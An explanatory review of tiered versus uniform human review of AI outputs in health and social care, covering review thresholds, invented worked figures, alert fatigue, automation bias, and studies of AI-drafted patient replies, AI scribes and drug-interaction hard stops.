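# Tiered human review of AI outputs in health and social care: workload, thresholds and staff acceptance

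## How tiered review differs from checking everything

Health and social care services use AI systems to draft replies to patients, summarise records, estimate which patients are about to get worse and suggest treatments. Some of the systems' mistakes could hurt somebody, so services usually have a member of staff review the outputs before they affect a patient. The reviewer can give every output the same attention, or give most of it to the outputs that look likely to be wrong or harmful.

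*Uniform review* gives every AI output the same human check, whatever its risk. *Tiered review*, which some writers call stratified review, varies the depth of the human check with the estimated risk of the output or case. The *threshold* is the risk level at which an output or case moves to a stricter tier. A clinic where a doctor reads each AI-drafted message before it goes out practises uniform review. If the clinic instead sends replies about appointment times unread and holds anything about medication for a pharmacist, it practises tiered review, and somebody has to decide which replies count as being about medication.

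Checking every output ensures that nothing reaches a patient unread, but reviewers can still miss errors, and their attention runs out. *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation*, a 2026 commentary on software that writes up consultations, warns against confusing a clinician's formal responsibility for a note with effective control of its errors. Checking everything also seems the natural way to satisfy the EU's AI Act, which demands human oversight of high-risk systems. However, *Balancing Innovation and Control*, a 2025 article on the Act, accepts that a human check on every output is not always practical or even necessary, and proposes oversight in proportion to the harm a patient could suffer.

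### The forms a tier can take

If a checking program detects a possible dose error in a discharge letter drafted by an AI system, the hospital could have it respond in at least five ways.

| Form | What happens to the letter | What it asks of staff |
|---|---|---|
| No action | It goes out; the program only logs its suspicion | Nothing |
| Passive notice | A coloured mark appears beside the dose | Nothing, unless the doctor notices the mark and chooses to look |
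| Dismissible pop-up | A window covers the letter | Read the window, or click it away |
| Hard stop | The system refuses to send it until the doctor meets a condition | Correct the dose, give a reason or get approval |
| Second reader | It goes to a pharmacist as well | Another person's time, and a wait |

*Friction* is any step that deliberately slows a user, such as a pop-up, a requirement to give a reason or a second reader. An *AI-triggered pause* is a kind of friction in which an AI system interrupts a staff member, who must deal with the interruption before continuing. A passive notice is not a pause, because staff can carry on without responding to it.

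A *hard stop* is an interruption that blocks an action until a condition is met, while a *soft stop* is one the user can dismiss. Published definitions differ on how demanding the condition has to be. Powers, Shiffman and colleagues (2018), in *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems*, reserve the term for alerts that forbid the action outright or allow it only when a third party overrides them. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina*, a 2021 interview study, includes any alert that the prescriber must respond to before moving on. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, a 2018 literature review, falls between them, giving a telephone call to a pharmacist as an example of a condition. Typing any reason into a box takes a few seconds, while getting a colleague's approval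 at three in the morning may take an hour. The North Carolina study also describes a pre-filled default, which doesn't stop the prescriber but fills in the prescription form with a quantity equal to three, five or seven days of opioids.

Staff who meet a pause can *accept* it, which means changing the decision, fully or partly, in the direction it suggests, or *override* it, which means dismissing it and keeping the original decision.

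### Severity of harm and uncertainty of the AI

"Risk" covers both how bad it would be if the output were wrong and how likely it is to be wrong. People often confuse these two estimates. A service can build its tiers on either.

Tiering by severity doesn't require a score from the AI. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a 2026 guide for clinicians, sorts types of use into three zones. Patient-education drafts and chart summaries for a clinician are green and get ordinary professional review. Diagnostic suggestions, risk alerts and drafts of patient messages are yellow and need mandatory human review, local validation and an audit trail. Autonomous prescribing and unsupervised triage are red and should be avoided without formal evidence and governance. Because the zones apply to types of use, every patient-message draft is yellow, even if it is correct. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and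 Human Oversight*, also tier by use case. When the risk is medium or high, a person takes part in each decision. When it is low, a person monitors from outside and intervenes if there are anomalies.

Tiering by uncertainty works case by case. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, describe arrangements in which the AI acts first and passes a case to staff when it meets predefined criteria for uncertainty or exceptions. Some models can return "I don't know" when their training data represent a case poorly. (Colour schemes can work at this level as well, as with AI Consult, a tool in Kenyan primary care that marks individual consultations green, yellow or red.)

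Using either estimate alone directs reviewers to the wrong outputs. Suppose a drafted reply about hospital parking has a 30% chance of being wrong, and a drafted dose of a blood thinner has a 2% chance. Tiers based only on uncertainty would send the parking reply for review and let the dose through. Tiers based only on severity would send every blood-thinner letter for review, though nearly all of them are correct. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, gives an example from outside health care. Misreading one letter in a paragraph of prose and misreading 1,250.00 as 12,500.00 count as errors of much the same size on the usual accuracy measures, but only the second affects money.

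Clinicians seem to reason about severity without prompting. Khan and Schnipper (2026), in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, interviewed 22 people at one Boston hospital, 15 of them clinicians who receive pop-up alerts on the wards. The clinicians tolerated false alarms, and even hard stops, for dangerous situations, but wanted less intrusive notices for the rest. They also wanted alerts to fit what they were doing, because someone rushing to enter admission orders will click through almost any alert. The sample is small and probably not typical, since only four of the clinicians volunteered in response to an email sent to about 444, and colleagues suggested the other eleven.

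### A worked example, with invented figures

Every number in this example is invented. An AI system produces 1,000 outputs a day, and 40 of them are seriously wrong.

Under uniform review, staff spend one minute on each of 1,000 outputs, or 1,000 minutes in total. A one-minute look finds 60% of serious errors, so they catch 24 of the 40 and miss 16.

In tiered review, a flag selects the outputs that staff check. Its *sensitivity*, the share of wrong outputs that it flags, is 80%, so it flags 32 of the 40 wrong outputs. Its *false positive rate*, the share of sound outputs that it flags, is 10%, so it also flags 96 of the 960 sound ones. Staff spend five minutes on each of these 128 outputs, or 640 minutes in all. This longer review finds 90% of the errors among the flagged outputs, so staff catch about 29. The eight wrong outputs that the flag misses are not checked.

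With tiered review, staff have caught five more errors in 360 fewer minutes. Most of the improvement comes from spending longer on each flagged output. If staff spent five minutes on all 1,000 outputs, they would catch 36 errors but need 5,000 minutes. The flag lets them spend the five minutes on outputs that have a one-in-four chance of containing an error. That figure (32 of 128) is the *positive predictive value*, the share of pauses that point to a real problem. Three in four pauses should therefore end in an override, so a 75% override rate does not prove carelessness.

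The drawback of tiered review is that nobody looks at eight of the wrong outputs. Uniform review missed twice as many errors, but somebody had at least looked at them, and a patient harmed by one of the eight can fairly complain that nobody checked it. Suppose a safety committee therefore lowers the threshold, which raises sensitivity to 95% and the false positive rate to 40%. The system then flags 38 wrong outputs and 384 sound ones, so staff spend 2,110 minutes on 422 reviews, and the positive predictive value is 9%. If reviewers still find 90% of the errors they see, they catch about 34.

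| Arrangement | Reviews | Minutes | Errors caught | Errors nobody checked | Minutes per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 60% detection | 1,000 | 1,000 | 24 | 0 | 42 |
| Tiered, higher threshold, 90% detection | 128 | 640 | 29 | 8 | 22 |
| Tiered, lower threshold, 90% detection | 422 | 2,110 | 34 | 2 | 62 |
| Tiered, lower threshold, 60% detection | 422 | 2,110 | 23 | 2 | 93 |

Reviewers may start to skim when more than nine in ten alerts are false alarms. If detection at the lower threshold falls back to 60%, as in the bottom row, they catch 23 errors, fewer than with either the higher threshold or uniform review, and take more than twice as long as with uniform review. Once detection drops below about 76%, reviewers catch fewer errors with the lower threshold than with the higher one.

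The committee had a less time-consuming option, which was to keep the higher threshold and have staff give the 872 unflagged outputs the old one-minute check. At 60% detection, staff would find about five of the eight errors among them, for a total of 34 errors found in 1,512 minutes. That matches the lower threshold's best result and takes ten fewer hours a day. The calculation assumes that errors the flag missed are as easy to spot as any others, but they may well be harder.

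### When a pause is worth its cost

Let *p* be the chance that an output is wrong, *d* the chance that the reviewer catches the error if there is one, *H* the harm that catching it avoids, and *c* the cost of the pause. With no pause, the expected loss is *pH*. With a pause, the service pays *c* for certain and still suffers the errors that the reviewer misses, so the expected loss is *c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*H*. Interrupting is worthwhile when the second sum is smaller:

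*c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*H* < *pH*, which simplifies to ***p* × *d* × *H* > *c***.

An interruption is justified when the chance of error (*p*), times the chance that the reviewer catches it (*d*), times the harm avoided (*H*), exceeds the burden of the pause (*c*). Dividing both sides by *dH* gives the threshold for interrupting, which is *p* greater than *c*/(*dH*).

Applying this to the invented example requires a unit for *H*. Suppose an escaped error takes 120 minutes to repair later, a crude stand-in for harm to a patient. A five-minute review that detects 90% of errors then saves more time than it takes when the chance of error is above 5/(0.9 × 120), or about 4.6%. At the higher threshold, 25% of pauses involve real errors, which is well above this level. At the lower threshold, the average across all 422 pauses is 9%, which is also above 4.6%, but the 294 pauses that the committee added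 contain only six errors, or 2%, so reviewing them takes more time than it saves. A lower threshold should therefore be judged by the pauses it adds, because the positive predictive value of the whole tier can hide how little those pauses achieve.

The committee could still be right. The added pauses break even if the harm from an escaped error is equivalent to about 272 minutes of someone's time, and a serious medication error surely does more harm than that. Almost any threshold is defensible if *H* is large enough and *d* does not fall.

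Others have derived similar rules for different settings. Lonkar derives one for routing doubtful financial documents to a person, but does not claim to have tested it empirically. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a team that checks AI drafts and sets the risk of error above which a draft should be reviewed at θ/(κ*K*), where θ is the cost of reviewer time, κ the rate at which reviewing removes the remaining errors, and *K* the loss from an error that escapes. Above that threshold, the best depth of review grows with the logarithm of the risk. With θ = 1, κ = 2 and *K* = 10, the threshold is 5%. The best review time is then about 0.35 hours for a draft at 10% risk and about 1.04 hours for one at 40%, so four times the risk calls for three times the review time. On this account, a scheme with two or three tiers approximates a sliding scale in a form that staff can remember.

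*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested whether an AI model acting as a reviewer would follow such a rule. Its prompt gave the time lost as 3 minutes per lookup and 10 hours per missed error. Checking a whole draft took 27 minutes, so it saved time on average when the error rate exceeded 27/600, or 4.5%. The model checked either almost nothing or almost everything, and switched between the two near that rate. The experiment gives no direct evidence about human reviewers, who, unlike the model, are rarely told both the error rate and the time lost to a missed error.

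The rule omits the harm reviewers do when they spoil correct outputs. If a reviewer wrongly changes a correct output with probability *f*, causing harm *G*, the benefit side becomes *pdH* − (1 − *p*)*fG*. When few outputs are wrong, 1 − *p* is close to one, so even a small *f* can noticeably reduce the benefit. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) simulated reviewers of varying accuracy on an environmental monitoring task. With reviewers who were right 70% of the time, a policy that accounted for their errors sent them 36.8% of cases, compared with 44.0% under a policy that assumed perfect reviewers, and it cut the total cost from 1.994 to 1.563 on the study's scale. When the penalty for missed cases was low, the total cost was slightly higher with review than without it.

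### Why the catch rate and the cost both move

It would be convenient if *d* and *c* were constants. Both depend on how many pauses there are.

*Alert fatigue* is declining attention to alerts after many useless ones, and it lowers *d*. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) provides the best measurement here. It analysed the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York from 2010 to 2013, which included more than 1.2 million on-screen reminders. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians became 30% less likely to accept any given reminder. Each rise of five percentage points in the share of repeats for the same patient went with a further 10% drop. The number of patients and visits a clinician handled made no difference, and responses to six newly launched reminders did not decline over the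 months. Alert fatigue may therefore come more from clutter within a visit than from a heavy caseload or the passing of time.

These are associations from conventional rule-based reminders, and "accepting" one meant clicking a button or opening a set of suggested orders, which is quite different from catching an error. Ancker and colleagues also cite an earlier review that found no relation across studies between the volume of alerts and the share overridden. Applying the 30% figure to an AI system would therefore be rash. The worked example depends only on the direction of the association, which interviews support. For *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia, who described attention failing at several points. Some did not notice alerts, particularly passive ones. Some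 recognised an alert from its title or colour and applied a verdict they had reached days earlier. Others were worn out by alerts that took effort to interpret. Several said that they had grown desensitised over time. The New York records did not show this, but six reminders are too few to rule it out with confidence.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion, or to trust its lack of a warning, without enough checking. *The EU AI Act*, a 2026 guide for healthcare facilities, describes the first form, in which a clinician accepts the AI's answer even when other evidence contradicts it. Uniform review is exposed to this form because reviewers can be quick to sign off a fluent draft. Tiered review is particularly exposed to the second. In the worked example, the lack of a flag on 872 outputs implies that they are safe, so a doctor who would once have noticed one of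 the eight bad ones may now miss it. The same doctor can also dismiss the flags that do appear.

Neither failure is easy to see in the logs. Poursoltan and colleagues point out that clinicians may barely edit an AI draft because it was good or because they read it poorly. They cite a study of AI systems that extracted hospital quality measures, in which nearly half of the disagreements between the AI and the human abstractors were due to human error. To estimate *d*, someone has to go back and establish whether the AI or the human was right.

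Staff also need to check a sample of outputs in the lowest tier, which are not normally reviewed. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish real-time oversight, which corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, which monitors aggregate results and changes the system. Sampling unflagged outputs is systemic oversight, and it takes many checks to measure a low error rate. If staff check 300 unflagged outputs thoroughly and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 1% (the upper 95% limit), so this result would not rule out the 0.9% unflagged error rate in the worked example.

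Each pause for review also delays the work waiting behind it, and this delay grows as reviewers get busier. Suppose the staff in the example have 1,200 minutes a day for review. The higher threshold takes up 53% of that time, uniform review 83%, and the lower threshold 176%, so under the lower threshold the queue never clears. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, waiting time contains the factor ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of capacity in use. That factor is about 1.1 at 53% and 5 at 83%, and it has no finite value at 100% or beyond. A reviewer who responds sensibly to longer delays will check fewer drafts. In one of their numerical cases, the reviewer's best threshold rose from a 10.6% chance of error to 32.9% as risky drafts became more common. Reviewers would then approve more drafts without reading them just when more drafts needed reading, even if no one was tired or lazy.

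This is a mathematical model of a single pooled team and includes no observations of real reviewers. Ancker and colleagues found that workload had no effect, which fits poorly with the model, but they counted patients and visits per year, which reveals little about how long the queue is on a busy afternoon.

### A well-calibrated score can have a bad threshold

*Probability calibration* is how closely the stated risk of error matches the observed frequency. If a score is well calibrated, about 30% of cases scored at 30% turn out wrong. The threshold is a separate decision about what to do with the score, so a service can have a well-calibrated score and a poorly chosen threshold, or the reverse.

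A service needs calibrated scores to apply the rule, because *c*/(*dH*) is a probability and can be compared only with scores that behave like probabilities. In the worked example, the rule put the threshold at 4.6%. If a hospital with a perfectly calibrated program set it at 50% instead, because 50% sounds like "more likely than not", an output with a 40% chance of serious error would go out unread. A badly calibrated program that doubles every risk would still stop exactly the same outputs as an accurate one if the hospital doubled the threshold to 9.2%, because the ranking is unchanged. A program that scores all 1,000 outputs at 4% when 40 of them are wrong is well calibrated but useless for tiering, because every output has the same score.

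Poursoltan and colleagues list calibration separately from the measures that depend on a threshold, such as alert frequency and positive predictive value, and they treat recalibrating the model and revising the alert threshold as different remedies. Calibration and the threshold are both easiest to judge in *shadow mode*, in which the AI runs and its outputs are logged but staff do not see them. Khan and Schnipper's interviewees described doing this for a few weeks, sometimes a month, before an alert went live. Once the alert is live, the data are harder to interpret. If a warning leads staff to prevent the event it warned of, the high score will look like a false alarm, and a team that recalibrates on those data could lower the scores of the patients the warning had helped. Shadow mode can show how many pauses to expect and how many would be real, but it cannot measure *d* or *c* because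 nobody has yet had to stop.

A threshold is a decision, so it matters who sets it and who has to work with it. At the Boston hospital, Khan and Schnipper found that quality and safety leaders feared that alerts would fail to fire, and preferred too many to too few. In terms of the rule, they set *H* high for everything and *c* close to zero, and the burden fell on the wards. The hospital's administration counted an alert as a success if it fired as designed. A team met monthly to review alerts that clinicians accepted 1% of the time or less, but it had to take any change back to the committees that had approved the alerts, and those committees were reluctant. The hospital had thousands of alerts and retired between zero and two a month.

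## Checking every output: AI-drafted messages and notes

A service can avoid choosing a threshold by having staff check everything. Hospitals usually do this with AI-drafted replies to patients' online portal messages and AI-drafted consultation notes. A clinician has to read, correct and approve each draft. Whether this is a good use of the clinician's time depends on how much of the time saved on typing is spent on reading and editing instead, and on how many errors the clinician catches.

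### From the patient's message to the reply

Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, describe how clinicians checked AI-drafted replies at the university hospital in Groningen, the Netherlands, over 16 weeks in 2024. One model sorted each patient message into one of four categories (general, results, medications or paperwork). Another model, GPT-4, then drafted a reply from the message and parts of the patient's record, such as allergies, medication and future appointments. The clinician saw the message and the draft, and chose whether to start from the draft or a blank page. The software did not let anyone send a draft straight to the patient.

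A doctor who starts from a blank page reads the message, decides what to say and types it. A doctor who starts from a draft has less to type, but also has to read the draft, compare it with the record and with what she would have said, and then repair it. The Groningen team timed these steps from audit logs, the automatic trail of who opened what in the record and when. These are the median times:

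| How the clinician replied | Messages | Reading before starting | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a blank page | 390 | 34 s | 88 s | 157 s |
| From the draft, but kept almost none of it | 302 | 54 s | 100 s | 171 s |
| From the draft, and kept a useful part | 227 | 53 s | 74 s | 153 s |

Useful drafts were associated with 14 seconds less writing and 19 seconds more reading. The total time was four seconds shorter, a difference that could easily be due to chance. (These figures are medians, so they don't add up as averages would.) The cut-off for "useful" was generous, at a 10% match in wording, and only a quarter of all replies reached it.

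The clinicians decided for themselves when to use a draft, and presumably did so when it looked good, so the comparison may overstate the drafts' benefit. On the other hand, replies that kept a useful part of the draft had a median of 54 words, against 34 for replies written from scratch, so clinicians sent patients more text for the same effort, though nobody asked patients whether they wanted it. Use also varied between departments, with neurologists starting from the draft 95% of the time and oncologists 21%, although every department had the same prompts.

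American studies from 2024 had already found much the same. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies, several from live deployments. At Stanford, clinicians used drafts for 20% of replies on average, and their reading and writing times did not change. At UC San Diego, access to drafts was associated with longer reading times, unchanged reply times and longer replies. In another deployment, clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with minimal or no edits. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of drafted replies, also reports low use, near-universal editing and inconsistent time savings.

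The Stanford clinicians nevertheless reported a lower task load and less exhaustion. Editing a draft may be less tiring than writing from scratch, even when it takes as long.

*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 staff at a large New York health system, who used 19.4% of the AI drafts. Turnaround was 6.76% faster, or about 20 seconds a message according to NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. These figures leave out any time spent reading unused drafts. The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that never got one, and the researchers could not tell for certain whether staff read the drafts they did not use. They estimated that if staff did read them, the time spent on each message rose by 135%, according to a passage that TechTarget quotes. A hospital could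 avoid this extra reading, without letting anything go out unread, by producing a draft only when a clinician asks for one.

### How much of a draft survives

To estimate how much editing AI drafts would need, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, compared drafts sentence by sentence with clinicians' own replies, using messages from a large American academic hospital. They measured how much of the draft matched the clinician's reply (the rest would need deleting) and how much of the clinician's reply was already in the draft (the rest would need adding).

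Three small models that a hospital could run on its own computers drafted replies to real messages that paid expert clinicians had also answered. Without further training, the models did badly. On average, 7% of the draft matched the clinician's reply, and the draft covered 26% of what the clinician wanted to say. After training on 144,000 past conversations, the match rose to 15% but coverage fell to 16%, probably because the models had learned to write less. According to JUCM, an urgent-care journal, the best models in the study cut the expected editing work by 25% to 26%.

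Nobody timed clinicians to obtain those percentages. They are based on the assumption that doctors edit a draft until it contains exactly what they would have written, which doctors don't do.

In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye surgeons in India answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery in three ways: writing from scratch, editing a draft from GPT-4o, and typing instructions for the model to revise the draft. Writing from scratch took 52 seconds on average and editing a draft took 28, so a draft seemed to save nearly half the time.

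However, the surgeons changed only 34 of the 144 drafts they could edit directly. Those 34 took 50 seconds each, about as long as writing from scratch. The remaining 110 must therefore have taken about 21 seconds each, including the time to read the question. Practically all of the saving came from drafts that the surgeons read and left alone. (Giving instructions was worse. When a surgeon wanted changes, it took 85 seconds.)

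One surgeon said he corrected AI drafts only where he strongly disagreed. He left in advice that patients could wash their hair after one week because it was "not completely wrong", though he would have said two. This is mild automation bias, and it is hard to say whether it would harm anyone. The surgeons did correct some plain errors, including a false statement that no needle goes into the eye during the operation and an instruction to go without food for six hours, when surgery under local anaesthetic requires only two.

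The drafts also improved the answers. Fellow surgeons, who didn't know how each answer was written, rated the answers that began as drafts as more accurate, more complete and less harmful than those written from scratch. They rated 14 of the unaided answers as harmful, against seven of the directly edited drafts. The unaided answers were about a quarter as long, so they left more out. The number of errors that reviewers miss in AI drafts should be compared with the number that busy doctors make unaided.

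Models have improved since these studies, and newer drafts may need less editing. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026) compared drafts from the Epic record system with drafts from two hospital-managed systems on 51 selected messages. Clinicians rated the hospital's own drafts higher and thought they would need less editing, mostly because they were more complete and more empathetic. The drafts differed less in correctness, and a few clinical recommendations still worried the raters. The paper concludes that a person must still read drafts before they are sent, but does not settle whether better drafts make that reading quicker.

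### Faulty drafts that doctors sent

Biro and colleagues (npj Digital Medicine, 2025) tested whether doctors catch errors when they review AI-drafted messages. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, they recruited 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore and Washington area. In a simulation, each doctor handled 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, which they could edit before "sending". Four of the drafts contained errors.

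Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four flawed drafts. One misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses in reply to a message about a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

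At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited. One doctor corrected all four. The average doctor found about a third of the errors, compared with the 60% of serious errors found by a one-minute check in the previous section's invented example.

If at least 13 doctors missed an error and at most nine sent that draft untouched, then at least four changed the draft and still left the error in. Neither account mentions this. These doctors may have softened the tone or cut a sentence. A hospital that measures careful review by counting edits will therefore overestimate how much checking goes on.

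Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the drafts and 75% said the drafts were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the good drafts contributed to the problem, because people watch a reliable system less closely. In their simulation, more than one draft in five was faulty. If errors are rarer in practice, doctors may well check drafts even less closely.

This was a small simulation with no real patients. Every message came with a draft, so the experiment did not measure how many of the doctors would have missed the blood clot when writing from scratch. Probably fewer would have missed it, since they would at least have had to form a view of what was wrong with the patient.

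### AI scribes

An AI scribe records a consultation, transcribes it and drafts the clinical note, which the doctor edits and signs. The doctor was in the room, so she can check the draft against her memory.

Akhlaghi, Freeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, compared the time needed to produce 248 notes at a Melbourne hospital with and without an AI scribe. Typing the final notes by hand would have taken 17.4 hours. With the scribe, the program needed 0.7 hours to generate the drafts, and the doctors needed 3.1 hours to read them and 6.5 hours to edit them. The total was 10.3 hours, which is 7.1 hours less than typing, or about 100 seconds less per note.

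Those figures are calculated from word counts and typical adult reading and typing speeds. Checking a note for errors is surely slower than ordinary reading. If the doctors read at half the assumed speed, the saving drops to about four hours. Only 20 of the 63 doctors with access used the scribe. The authors' affiliations include NexusMD, which supplied the software.

The Melbourne doctors mainly added text to the notes, inserting about 18,000 words and deleting about 2,300. For 83% of the additions, the program had recorded the information in the transcript but left it out of the note. *For the record*, a review of such tools in dentistry and wider healthcare, warns that omissions may be particularly hard to spot because the reader has to recognise what is absent. The doctors found hundreds of omissions, but the number they missed is unknown.

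Randomised trials have found smaller savings per note. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) assigned 238 doctors at UCLA to Microsoft's DAX, Nabla or neither. EMARKETER's *AI scribes raise ROI questions after minimal time saved in study* reports that Nabla saved 23 seconds a note against the control group, and that DAX saved five seconds, which was not statistically significant. The trial was short and covered only one centre, limitations noted in UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. Another randomised trial found a larger saving of 0.36 hours a day, or about 22 minutes, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. In a post reprinted by OncoDaily, Karandeep Singh of UC San Diego Health said the first two trials showed savings of 7 to 22 minutes a day, but that some of these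 figures may be too high because they rely on the record vendor's own usage data.

Studies without a control group can badly overstate how much time scribes save. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes* describes one group of 3,442 doctors in which time per note fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes among scribe users and from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes among non-users, so only about 12 seconds of the users' 30-second reduction can be attributed to the scribe.

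Other tasks also take up some of the time saved on documentation. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* reports a study of 8,581 clinicians in which adopting a scribe was associated with 16.0 fewer minutes of documentation over eight scheduled hours, but only 13.4 fewer minutes in the record system overall, though the margins of error overlap. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, a simulation in primary care, documentation fell from 36.3% of the consultation to 11.2%, but consultations that included reviewing the note were not significantly shorter.

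As with drafted messages, scribes seem to benefit staff more than the minutes saved would suggest. *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* reports that both DAX and Nabla improved doctors' well-being in a randomised trial, and the trial with the 22-minute saving found less work exhaustion. However, AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, points out that people remember what they have written better than what they have only read, so doctors who use scribes may remember less about their patients. If so, they would also have a weaker memory to check the next note against.

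### Nurses, care homes and social workers

Most of these times come from doctors. *Beyond human ears*, a review of the risks of scribes, says that most implementations have focused on physicians, and describes the gains for nurses only as potential. But it cites an observational study of 119 allied health professionals, including physiotherapists and podiatrists. For drafted messages, the review by Hu and colleagues includes a deployment that involved 12 nurses, along with doctors and medical assistants. The nurses were the most likely to recommend the tool, and more than 90% thought that it improved efficiency, empathy and tone. These opinions are only weak evidence of how well a nurse can check the tool's drafts.

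None of this shows how long care home staff would need to check an AI-written daily record, or how long a social worker would need to check the account of a home visit. Checking may be harder in these settings. A doctor's note often follows a short conversation with one patient, whereas a social worker may spend an hour with several family members who disagree. Scribes sometimes attribute a remark to the wrong person, and in a child-protection file, a threat attributed to the wrong parent could affect where a child lives. When a care worker writes up several residents at the end of a shift, the entries are short and alike, so a wrong one looks much like the rest.

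### Whether a clinician in the loop is a safeguard

A "human in the loop" is a person who must approve a system's output. In *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon (2026) notes that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs. He argues that this shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, and that doctors are not a reliable failsafe. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) reports a similar argument by the law professor W. Nicholson Price II.

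Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a more constructive commentary by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen in npj Digital Medicine. They argue that a clinician's judgment protects patients only if the clinician knows the system, has time to assess its outputs, has the authority to challenge them and can intervene in practice. They want hospitals to build these conditions into how they buy, run and retire AI systems, instead of relying on individual clinicians to be vigilant.

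Drafting tools meet some of these conditions poorly. The Groningen clinicians took a compulsory online course but could not see the prompts that shaped the drafts. A doctor who doesn't know which parts of the record a draft drew on cannot tell whether it reflects last week's blood test. Clinicians are also short of time. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues cite figures of up to 20 messages and 50 minutes in the inbox a day, with more than a third of that time outside working hours.

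Authority is less of a problem with drafted messages than with AI recommendations, because a doctor can discard a draft without explaining why. Toro-Tobon gives the example of a thyroid nodule that a doctor judges to be a harmless cyst but an AI tool flags as probably cancer. To override the tool, the doctor has to document the reasons, reassure the patient and risk blame if the tool turns out to be right.

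A reviewer can correct a draft but not the cause of the error, so the same mistake may recur in a colleague's inbox. Abulibdeh (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, calls human oversight "symbolic reassurance", partly because a single reviewer cannot detect some harms to particular groups of patients. If drafts were slightly more dismissive of pain in one group, a careful reviewer who sees one draft at a time could miss the pattern.

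The law does not clearly guarantee reviewers enough time. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* says that the EU's AI Act puts most duties on the developer, and requires the institution using a high-risk system to assign oversight to someone with the necessary competence, training and authority. A hospital could arguably meet that requirement with a well-trained doctor who has 40 messages to clear before lunch and little time to check each one. The Groningen hospital considered its drafting tool to be outside the EU's medical device rules, on the grounds that it has no medical purpose and gives no decision support. When no regulator has assessed a tool as a medical device, more depends on the clinician's check of each draft.

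Defenders of full review can reply that it keeps responsibility clear, because a named person has approved every message and a patient who is harmed knows whom to ask. Patients seem to want this. *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine* says that they often need a doctor's oversight to trust the technology, but also that hospitals and developers may share liability with the doctor, so a doctor's signature may not settle who is legally responsible. Toro-Tobon's complaint is about what this arrangement means for the doctor. Having one person answer for the errors is convenient for everyone else, but if she catches only a third of them, it is hardly fair to her and does little to help the patient.

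A better reply is that full review catches errors that no flag would select. The draft about stomach viruses was fluent, and it was sensible for most children who are vomiting. A program that looked for doubtful wording or dangerous drugs would probably have passed it, but five of the 20 doctors noticed the problem. One of the Indian surgeons said he would answer a question about swimming differently for a villager who swims in a well and a city patient who uses a pool. A flag cannot select such an error if only the doctor knows the relevant fact. *For the record* also cites evidence that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, a far better result than the doctors achieved in Biro's simulation. Those notes came from an older technology, in which a misheard word often makes a sentence nonsensical, whereas a generated note with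 something missing still reads well.

Full review can work, but how well probably depends on how easy the errors are to spot. A hospital that relies on full review could test it using Biro's method, by planting a few faulty drafts each month, blocking them from reaching patients, and counting how many the doctors correct.

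## Drug-safety alerts: severity tiers and a hard stop that caused harm

A clinician who reviews an AI draft has to find the errors herself, whereas a prescribing alert interrupts her to point out a suspected error. When a doctor orders a medicine, the software compares it with the patient's other medicines and shows a warning if two of them are listed as interacting badly.

Most of these alerts follow fixed rules and are much older than current AI systems. They are relevant here because hospitals have sorted them into tiers, and used some of them to block orders, for more than 20 years. No other kind of alert has such a long record of what staff do when software stops them. The comparison is limited because an interaction alert checks a person's decision, whereas the reviewers in the previous section were checking a machine's output. An alert's tier also depends on how dangerous the drug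 pair is in general, not on the chance that the order is wrong for a particular patient.

### Severity tiers in Boston

Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates*, compared alerts at two academic hospitals from February 2004 to February 2005. Both used the same service to check for interactions, but only one displayed alerts differently by severity, with hard stops for the most severe.

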